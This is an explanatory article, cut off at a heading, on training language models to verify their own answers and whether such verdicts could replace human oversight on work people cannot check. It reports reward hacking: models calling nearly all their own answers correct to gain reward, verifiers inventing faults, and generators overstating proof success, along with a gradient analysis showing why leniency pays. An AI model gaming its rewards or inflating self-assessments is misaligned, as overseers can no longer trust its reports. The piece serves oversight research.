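# Could models trained to check their own work supervise themselves on tasks people cannot check?

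## What would it mean for a model to supervise itself?

In trained self-verification, developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge whether its own answers are correct. Much of the published work concerns mathematics, but the method is of wider interest because the common ways of training a model by reward need someone or something to tell good answers from bad ones. People can judge some of what models now produce only slowly, only in part, or perhaps not at all. If a model's judgements of its own work were reliable enough, developers could use them where human judgements are missing.

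### Training by reward

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, picking each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so two attempts at the same question can end differently. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The developer samples several answers to a question, gives each one a number (the reward), and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. If two of eight sampled answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 in the adjustment and each incorrect one gets −0.25. Over many questions, these adjustments raise pass@1, the probability that a single sampled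 answer is correct.

The procedure runs the same way whether or not the rewards are accurate. If the grader gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, training makes that answer more likely. Whether training improves the model therefore depends on where the rewards come from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people, who compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score new answers in people's place. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that such reward models are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For mathematics and code, developers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program either compares each answer with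 a reference answer already known to be correct or runs a test. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this reward as R(y, y\*), where y is the model's answer and y\* the reference. Where no y\* exists, the developer has to build a reward from the question and the model's answer alone.

That restriction has shaped what models learn. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His criteria include being able to check an answer in seconds and to check many answers at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this limit when it built its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for tasks without a reliable reward signal, the developers used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes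 that automatic checks complement human feedback rather than replace it, since subjective and context-dependent tasks still need people.

### Where human judgement runs out

People cannot always do the checking, though. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the best-known statement of the difficulty. It asks readers to imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. RLHF works well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, which they could not do in this case.

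No models that far beyond their supervisors were available to study, so the team built an analogy. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system, and the researchers tested whether the large model would outperform the small one after training on its flawed labels. It usually did, by margins that varied greatly with the task. The researchers expected this for a reason that also underlies trained self-verification. A model that can write complicated code presumably also has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions, so the supervisor only has to draw out the skill of judging rather than teach it. Burns and colleagues also noted that the analogy could make the method look better than it is, because a future model may predict human judgements so well that it learns to reproduce human errors instead of using its own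 better knowledge.

The million lines were a thought experiment in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had a real case. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The episode is useful because "beyond human checking" covers three different situations, and recent mathematics has examples of at least two.

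Some work can be checked, but too slowly to supply the rewards for a training run, even if the check can settle a single case. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify it as a whole, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts. A committee of five physicists is now withholding a 1,147-page proof by an OpenAI model, on quantum Yang-Mills theory, until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The problem is milder for research-level proofs of more ordinary size, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Outside mathematics, Wei gives the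 example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test.

Other work can be checked only in part. Mathematicians can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the October release's main results have such a translation. Even a complete translation may not match the written proof. OpenAI released Lean code with its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the argument in the written paper, so the computer's check did not cover that argument. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution.

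The hardest grade is work that people cannot check at all, because nobody knows the answer and no experiment or formal proof is feasible. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will eventually require training on such work. Clear current examples are hard to find. Most mathematics does not qualify, since a patient enough expert or a Lean translation could in principle establish whether an answer is correct. The best candidate may be the last item in Burns and colleagues' example, because a reviewer who cannot follow the code has no reference for judging the model's answers about it.

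These grades differ in how much an overseer can find out about a checker. Where checking is slow, the overseer can fully review a few answers chosen at random. Where it is partial, the overseer can compare the checker's judgements with the parts that a computer has confirmed. Where people can check nothing, the overseer can do neither, although a substitute for human judgement would be most useful there.

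### Generator, verifier and verdict

The generator produces an answer, and the verifier judges whether it is right. The verifier's judgement, called the verdict, is either accept or reject, or a score. The generator and verifier can be separate models, but in self-verification one model fills both roles. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models trained only to assess whether their own solutions were correct.

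A verifier can err by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepts is its false acceptance rate. Accepting wrong answers is usually the more dangerous error for oversight, because an accepted mistake is treated as finished work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a DeepSeek system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, reports that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

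Developers can use a model's verdict in three ways, and DeepSeekMath-V2 includes all three. First, they can use it to choose among answers. For the hardest competition problems, the model wrote 64 candidate proofs, produced 64 analyses of each, and kept and refined the proofs with the highest scores. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Second, developers can use the verdict as a reward in training. The proof generator learned from the verifier's score for each proof. Third, they can use it to warn an overseer. When Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs, they either discarded the cases that repeated analyses could not settle or sent them to human experts.

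When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the harm depends on how its verdict is used. In choosing among answers, the result is one bad answer. In training, the verdict rewards the mistake, so the generator makes it more often and the verifier has to check it again. In a warning system, the expert gets no warning and never looks at the answer. Evidence that verdicts work for choosing among answers therefore does not establish that they are safe to use as rewards or warnings.

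### How much a verdict is worth

The standard measure of a verifier's usefulness is the generation–verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define as the improvement in a model's answers when its own verdicts reweight them. With verdicts that only accept or reject, the definition comes down to a subtraction:

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − average accuracy of all answers

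A gap of zero means the verdicts are no better than picking an answer at random, and a negative gap means they are worse. Song and colleagues point out that a model that is already right 99% of the time cannot have a gap above one percentage point, however good its verdicts. They therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible.

The gap depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the quality of the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a generator attempts one problem 2,000 times. If 20% of the attempts are right, the verifier accepts 380 of the 400 right answers and 320 of the 1,600 wrong ones. About 54% of the 700 accepted answers are right, so the gap is 34 points. On a harder problem, where only 5% of the 2,000 attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 95 of the 100 right answers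 and 380 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Only 20% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 15 points.

| Share of attempts that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380 | 320 | 54% | 34 points | 43% |
| 5% | 95 | 380 | 20% | 15 points | 16% |

The verifier has not become worse between the two rows. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor, 95 ÷ 20 or 4.75, but on the harder problem those odds start much lower. In general, if p is the share of right answers, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f its false acceptance rate, then

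share of accepted answers that are right = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)f)

To make accepted answers 90% reliable, this verifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 2.6% on the easier problem and about 0.6% on the harder one. A positive gap is therefore a weak guarantee. On the harder problem, using the verdicts to choose an answer quadruples accuracy, but four in five answers the verifier accepts are still wrong.

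One remedy is to ask for several verdicts and accept an answer only if every verdict is favorable. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a version of this, adding a model's solution to the training data only if it passes three different checks, each repeated a set number of times. If the errors in the example were independent across verdicts, requiring three approvals would cut the false acceptance rate from 20% to 0.8%, and accepted answers to the harder problem would be right about 85% of the time. But if the 20% consists of particular wrong answers that the verifier accepts every time, repetition removes none of them. The risk is greater when a model judges its own work, because whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to approve it.

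### The labels behind a label-free verdict

A verifier's verdict on a new problem is a label-free signal because it needs no reference answer or human judgement of that problem. But the verifier itself may have been trained on human labels. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematical experts score a random sample of them. The verifier was rewarded for matching the experts' scores. An automated procedure replaced human annotation entirely only in the last two rounds of training, and that procedure was built on the verifier trained with the experts' scores.

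Developers normally need labels to train a model to verify its own work, but not to use it as a verifier afterwards. This does not count against the method, any more than a doctor's need for teachers counts against her diagnoses. But nobody needs a verifier to repeat judgements that experts can already make easily, so the question is whether skill learned from labelled problems extends to problems that nobody could have labelled.

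Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the new papers from the October release, and it dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot check the proof has no way to tell whether that verdict was correct.

### Three conditions

Three things would have to be true for a model's verdicts on its own work to replace human labels on problems without reference answers. Experimenters can test each one on problems that have reference answers, by hiding the answers from the model and using them only to score the result.

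1. The verdicts must stay honest when reward depends on them. Honesty here implies nothing about intentions: it means that the verdict continues to reflect whatever the model can tell about correctness. A model's judgement of itself is, as Shafayat and colleagues stress, only a proxy for being right, and training pushes on the proxy. The condition fails if, in the course of training, the model's verdicts on its own answers become more favourable while its accuracy against the hidden answers stalls or falls.

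2. Skill at checking must transfer to harder problems than those in the verifier's training. Holding the false acceptance rate steady would not be enough, as the example shows, because right answers become rarer as problems get harder. The condition fails if, on problems above the training level, wrong answers crowd out right ones among those that the verifier accepts.

3. The verifier's errors must not coincide with the generator's. A shared error is a mistake that the generator makes and that the verifier, for the same underlying reason, accepts. The condition fails if a model accepts its own mistakes markedly more often than it accepts equally subtle mistakes by unrelated models, or if the wrong answers that survive repeated checking are the ones that it produces most often.

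## How is a model trained to check its own work?

Training a verifier requires answers labeled right or wrong. The model can produce the answers by attempting problems, but labels are harder to get, and the main published methods get them from different sources. The easiest source is a reference answer to compare with the model's. A complete worked solution can also show where an attempt went wrong. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so DeepSeek had mathematical experts provide the labels.

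### Labels from reference answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong. A developer can reuse those marks as labels to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* isolates the effect of training models to check their own work. Its experiments rewarded models only for judging their own answers correctly, not for solving problems. The researchers used three small versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. At each step, the model attempted a batch of mathematics questions several times each, and a program labelled every attempt by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers discarded unusable attempts and any question the model had got wrong every time. From the rest, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, because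 a model that is mostly wrong could otherwise earn rewards by rejecting every attempt. The model then read a question with one of its own attempts and received a reward if its verdict matched the label.

After 1,000 training steps, these models solved problems about as well as models given 1,000 steps of ordinary training to answer problems, and they wrote much less. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with length in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes.

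| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained only to check | Length, trained to answer | Length, trained only to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so parity with ordinary training does not show how much either method improved them. A separate test of the smallest model, which took the most frequent of its sampled answers, gives some idea. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to check, so both kinds of training helped only slightly. Although the averages were similar, the largest model did worse after training to check on AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition,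 scoring 11.7% against 18.1% after training to answer.

The researchers suspected that practice at judging answers helps a model produce them because the model learns to catch mistakes while it is still reasoning. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4.1, insert errors into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each Qwen model to continue from there. The model trained to check recovered markedly more often than the untrained model, while the one trained to answer recovered only slightly more often.

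Learning to answer improves checking much less than learning to check does, at least in the smallest models. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged solutions by a different model, its accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% after training to check, but only to 46.0% after training to answer. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5% and 68.8% respectively. The difference may therefore be partly specific to small models.

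A developer can train a model both to answer and to check answers. Alternating between phases of the two raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to answer, and gave the best averages in the study for the smallest and largest models. For the mid-sized model, training only to check did about as well as alternating. Mixing both tasks into every training step worked less well, and for the largest model it gave a lower average than training only to answer.

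### What the reward for a verdict encourages

Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, merge the two tasks completely. The model writes its answer and then its verdict in a single pass, and one reward covers both:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Training this way took between 51% and 71% as long as with RISE, an earlier method that runs answering and checking separately. But the rewards in the table are biased towards the verdict "correct". If an answer has probability q of being right, "correct" earns q on average and "incorrect" earns 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q), so "correct" earns more whenever q is above one third. A model that maximised this reward would therefore approve some answers that were more likely wrong than right, which raises the false acceptance rate.

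Pan and colleagues saw an extreme version of this early in training. The models called almost all of their own answers correct, and because the answers were improving, this earned more and more reward without any skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models started to tell them apart only when their answers began improving more slowly.

By the end of training, models trained to check their own work judged their answers much more accurately than models trained only to answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, the smallest model judged its own answers correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% after answer-only training. For the largest model, the figures were 73.7% and 46.6%. Accuracy at solving problems also rose, but only by 1.4 to 2.6 points over answer-only training, and part of that gain came from an unrelated change to the training algorithm. Without that change, the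 gain was 0.8 to 1.6 points.

At all three model sizes, the trained models' verdicts were less accurate on two of the five benchmarks than rejecting every answer would have been. The smallest model solved 4.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, so rejecting every answer would have been right 95.4% of the time, while the trained model's verdicts were right 91.7% of the time. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, rejecting every answer would have scored 81.3%, and the trained model scored 61.4%. On the other three benchmarks, the trained verdicts were more accurate than always accepting or always rejecting. The models had therefore learned something about correctness, though this was least reliable on two of the benchmarks that differed from their training problems.

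RL^V, the method that Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, propose, uses the same labels without making the verdict a matter of reward. The model sees a question, one of its own solutions and a request to say whether the solution is correct. Training then directly raises the probability of the right word, "Yes" or "No". The combined objective is

total objective = reward for answering + λ × log-probability of the right verdict

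where λ sets how much weight checking gets. Once trained, the probability that the model gives to "Yes" serves as a score. The model can write many solutions and choose the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. On MATH500 with 512 solutions per problem, this gave accuracy 4% higher than the same procedure with a model trained only to answer, and Sareen and colleagues also report gains on harder problems than those in training.

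Whether checking improved the first answer depended on the algorithm. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, pass@1 peaked at a λ of about 1. With GRPO, which also rescales rewards by their spread, more weight on checking raised the accuracy of verdicts from about 50% (chance on a balanced set) to about 80%, but the share of problems the model solved fell from about 54% to 35%. *Learning to Self-Verify* also used GRPO and found no such loss, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the difference. The two studies also trained the verdict differently, one by reward and the other by direct prediction, and no shared set-up tested which choice matters.

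Training a model only to check answers can thus make it better at producing them, but the improvement is modest, and the evidence comes from small models working on mathematics problems with known answers.

### A verifier that learns from a better-informed copy

Another weakness of a right-or-wrong label is that it can teach a verifier that a solution fails, but not at which step. For a model that will revise its work, the location of the mistake may be more useful than the verdict.

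Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use reference solutions to train a model to find flaws in attempted solutions. A model that cannot find the flaw in a plausible attempt often can when it also has a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. They therefore run the same model under two prompts, as a teacher and as a student. Both see the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher sees the reference solution. The student is trained to write the criticism that the teacher would have written, and at test time it works without the teacher or the reference solution.

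The objective has two parts:

loss = D(student's critique, teacher's critique) + λ × verdict loss

A critique here means the whole response, including the verdict and the explanation. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when the student is exactly as likely as the teacher to write any given critique. Wu and Raghunathan use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for D. The verdict loss comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the student whenever its verdict agrees with the reference.

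The training worked when the student wrote its own critiques and the teacher's probabilities were used to correct it along the way. When the researchers instead had the student copy the teacher's finished critiques, it did not improve. They attribute this to the student never practising how to recover from its own poor beginnings, which it will produce when it works alone.

The researchers tested the verifier in a loop. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it with an explanation. After a rejection, the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. Both models started from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The mathematics problems were either "hard", meaning the untrained generator succeeded in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, or "hardest", meaning it never succeeded. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems.

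On the hardest mathematics problems, the loop reached 5.5% accuracy with the trained verifier, roughly double its accuracy with an untrained one. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 27.4%, a smaller relative gain. Training the verifier only on right-or-wrong labels helped a little.

The largest effect appeared when Wu and Raghunathan repeated the procedure on SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science:

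| Model and checking | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-checking | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verification | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The 1.5% in the first row is consistent with the generator never having solved these problems, because "never" means in 32 attempts. A generator that succeeds 1.5% of the time would fail 32 times in a row in about 62% of cases. The problems were therefore nearly, but perhaps not completely, beyond its ability. Even so, untrained self-checking added almost nothing, while the trained verifier helped the small model outperform one about 30 times its size.

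Part of the gain came from better verdicts. With an untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round but accuracy did not improve. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right. The rest of the gain came from better explanations. To measure the effect of explanations alone, the researchers gave the generator perfectly accurate verdicts and varied only the explanation. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 points over simply saying that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained verifier's explanations raised it by another 3.2 points.

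A verifier trained this way can also be smaller than the generator. A verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4%, compared with 27.4% for one with 8 billion, and one with 1.7 billion did about as well as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan next froze the verifier and trained the generator, which had been fixed until then. They started with a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. It wrote a solution, read the verifier's criticism and revised, and its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference answer.

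Training the generator to use criticism also raised the accuracy of its first attempts, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain. When the verifier was also present at test time, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 27.3%.

The most interesting variant for self-supervision omits the trained verifier. During training, the generator criticised its own work without seeing a reference solution. The table compares this variant with the alternatives, combining results for both grades of problem.

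| How the generator was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, criticising itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |

Self-criticism alone accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points by which the first attempt improved. Wu and Raghunathan describe this variant as free of reference solutions because nobody has to write out a solution. It still requires a known answer, since the generator's reward came from comparing its final answer with that one. The self-criticism only supplied text for the generator to read before its next attempt, so a bad criticism could waste an attempt but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

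### Expert-scored proofs

Neither kind of reference helps much with proofs, because a theorem usually has no final answer to compare against and a valid proof may look nothing like the published one. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore starts from human judgement of complete proofs.

The experts who scored proofs for Shao and colleagues used a three-step scale. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, lists any faults it finds and then gives its own score. Its reward is

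verifier reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and "format" is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn this reward in full by giving the correct low score and inventing faults to justify it. Its explanation would then be useless both to a person reading it and to a generator trying to repair the proof.

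To close the hole, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, which means judging whether the faults that a verifier reports really exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward then became

verifier reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verification score

so that an analysis with invented faults loses reward even if its score is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Both halves of that result need care. The quality figures came from the meta-verifier, the same model whose approval the verifier had learned to win, and not from a fresh round of expert grading. And since the scores became no more accurate, the improvement lay in the reasons given for a verdict.

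Wu and Raghunathan tried a version of meta-verification and saw little effect. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, and they worked with a much smaller model on problems with final answers. Their result is a reason for caution about how widely meta-verification helps, but they did not test DeepSeek's version.

### Rewarding a proof and its self-analysis together

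Next came the generator. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to do both. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, in the verifier's format and under the same scoring rules. Its reward is

R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

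Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the generator gave itself, and m is the meta-verification score for the self-analysis. If the format is right and m is 1, the formula gives the following rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
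| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and the same proof presented as correct earns nothing. A proof without faults earns far more than either, so the best strategy is to look for faults and repair them before finishing. The formula also avoids the bias in FABSVer's reward because it gives the self-analysis its own term. The generator earns more by giving a proof full marks than by failing it only when the verifier is more likely to pass the proof than to fail it. However, the generator learns to match the verifier's score even where the verifier is wrong.

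The team then trained the two models in rounds, training the verifier first each time and starting the generator from it. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs. In the contest tests, the final generator wrote and checked proofs by itself.

### How automatic labels replaced the experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, so the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up, and experts took longer to score them. Shao and colleagues first tried to speed up the scoring by giving experts several of the verifier's analyses to review. They noticed that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and that running more analyses raises the chance that at least one finds a real error. If each analysis had a one-in-ten chance of spotting a particular error, 32 independent analyses would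 find it about 97% of the time.

These two observations became a procedure for labelling proofs without experts:

1. The verifier writes a number of independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
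4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives review, the proof gets a 1.

Shao and colleagues sent unsettled proofs to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure supplied all the labels. They write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

The procedure protects the labels less against missed faults than against false accusations. The meta-verifier must confirm a reported fault several times before the report affects a label, but if no fault is found, the proof counts as correct without any such confirmation. The missing agreement figures would therefore matter most for proofs labelled 1.

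### Contest results and who graded them

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It solved 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. It also solved 11 of 12 problems completely on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, scoring 118 of 120 points, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, following that benchmark's guidelines. The model beat DeepMind's olympiad system on the basic half and was competitive with it on the advanced half.

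DeepSeek's verifier graded the rest. This included a comparison on 91 problems at the level of the Chinese high-school league, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. It also included the self-correction experiment, on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO. The generator revised its proofs up to seven times, and their scores rose with each additional revision allowed. The proof it rated highest out of 32 attempts also scored above average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. But DeepSeek had trained the generator to earn high scores from this verifier and to predict them. The experiment therefore shows that the generator and verifier agree, but they might also agree when both are wrong.

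The expert-graded contests provide a better test of the verdicts. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. An overseer would want this result, but the sample is small. Across the three contests, the model fell short of a full solution on only four problems, and only those four could have revealed a wrong proof that passed every check.

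The medals also do not establish that training a verifier was necessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level in 2025 by running publicly available models in a loop of checking and revision. Top IMO scores have also risen since then. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, puts the 2025 results of Google DeepMind and OpenAI at 35 of 42 points, equivalent to five solved problems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores on that year's problems. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), they did not publish all the technical details, so the scores cannot be credited to any particular way of training a verifier.

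*MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a version of the MiniMax-M3 model trained to write proofs, check them and repair them in response to criticism. The developers designed its verifier specifically to accept few incorrect proofs. In tests, the model wrote many candidate proofs, ranked them by its own judgement and returned the winner of a tournament. With this method, it scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 American olympiad.

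*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) addresses meta-verification more directly. It trains a verifier with rewards from a meta-verifier, which compares each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's account of the proof. This ties the reward to human judgement more closely than a model's assessment of the analysis would. A proof passes only if all eight separate checks accept it. On proofs outside the training data, the system scored 82.1 on a version of the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and clearly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This supports the claim that developers can train good verifiers for proofs, though experts again supplied the standard.

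### From contest proofs to open problems

Shao and colleagues hope to go beyond contest problems. They argue that self-verification matters most for open problems, which have no known solution to compare a proof with. They point out that human mathematicians can find an error in a proof without knowing a correct one. If a model can learn the same skill, it doesn't need a reference solution either. DeepSeek's verifier uses only the problem, the proof and the scoring rules.

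A proof that survives a long, serious search for faults is more likely to be valid than one that survives a short search. On a harder problem, the developer can therefore use more computing power to check proofs, then use the results as labels to train a better verifier, which in turn is used to train a better generator. If each round of this cycle works, computation gradually replaces the human expert.

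This is a stronger case than the one for methods based on reference answers. Those methods can get labels only from problems that somebody has already solved, whereas an expert can score a new proof of an unsolved problem. The cycle also suggests a concrete way for a verifier to keep pace with its generator. Its weak point is the step from one round to the next, because the automatic labels for harder proofs are only as good as the verifier and meta-verifier that produce them, and those models learned from easier proofs. If they miss a new kind of error, they label the faulty proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of error. DeepSeek ran two rounds without expert labels, on competition problems that experts could still have checked. Shao and colleagues present the result as evidence that the research direction is feasible, with significant challenges left.

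All the methods started with data that people could check. *Learning to Self-Verify* removed the questions that the model always got wrong, on the grounds that they were too hard for it and taught it little. Wu and Raghunathan trained on problems that their generator could not solve, but those problems came with known solutions. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model trained by their method could act as the grader for further training on unlabelled problems, but leave that experiment to future work.

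## What happens when a model is rewarded by its own verdict?

Other researchers have tried versions of the experiment that Pan and colleagues left to future work. In these experiments, a model answers a question and is rewarded according to its own judgement of the answer, with no reference answer to correct that judgement.

### Two ways to earn more reward

Suppose one model both writes answers and judges them. Let π be the probability that it writes a particular answer to a question, and v the probability that it then accepts that answer. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward for the question is

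J = sum of π × v over all possible answers

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇J. Both π and v depend on the same parameters, so the rule for differentiating a product gives two terms:

∇J = E[v ∇log π] + E[∇v]

E is the average over the answers the model currently writes. The answer term, E[v ∇log π], makes the model more likely to write answers it accepts. The verdict term, E[∇v], makes it more likely to accept the answers it already writes, right or wrong. *Soft-SVeRL*, a paper from Cohere, makes this argument in words and concludes that nothing in ordinary training favors better answers over inflated verdicts.

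A model can gain at least as much reward by judging its answers more leniently as by getting more of them right. With the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.35 on a problem where 20% of attempts are right. Raising the share of right answers by ten percentage points lifts the reward to 0.425, while raising the false acceptance rate by ten points lifts it to 0.43. On the harder problem, where only 5% of attempts are right, the same increase in false acceptance adds 0.095 to the reward, compared with 0.075 for the increase in right answers. Leniency is probably also easier to learn, since a habit of accepting answers works on every question.

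The process also reinforces itself. Once the model accepts everything, every answer earns the same reward, so none earns more than the average, the answer term vanishes, and training no longer favors one answer over another.

A developer can leave out the verdict term by treating each verdict as a fixed number and adjusting the model only through its answers. The verdicts may still drift, because training changes the parameters that produce them and the reward does nothing to correct the drift. The developer could instead reward the verdict's accuracy separately from the answer, but that requires something to measure its accuracy against.

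### Always-yes collapse

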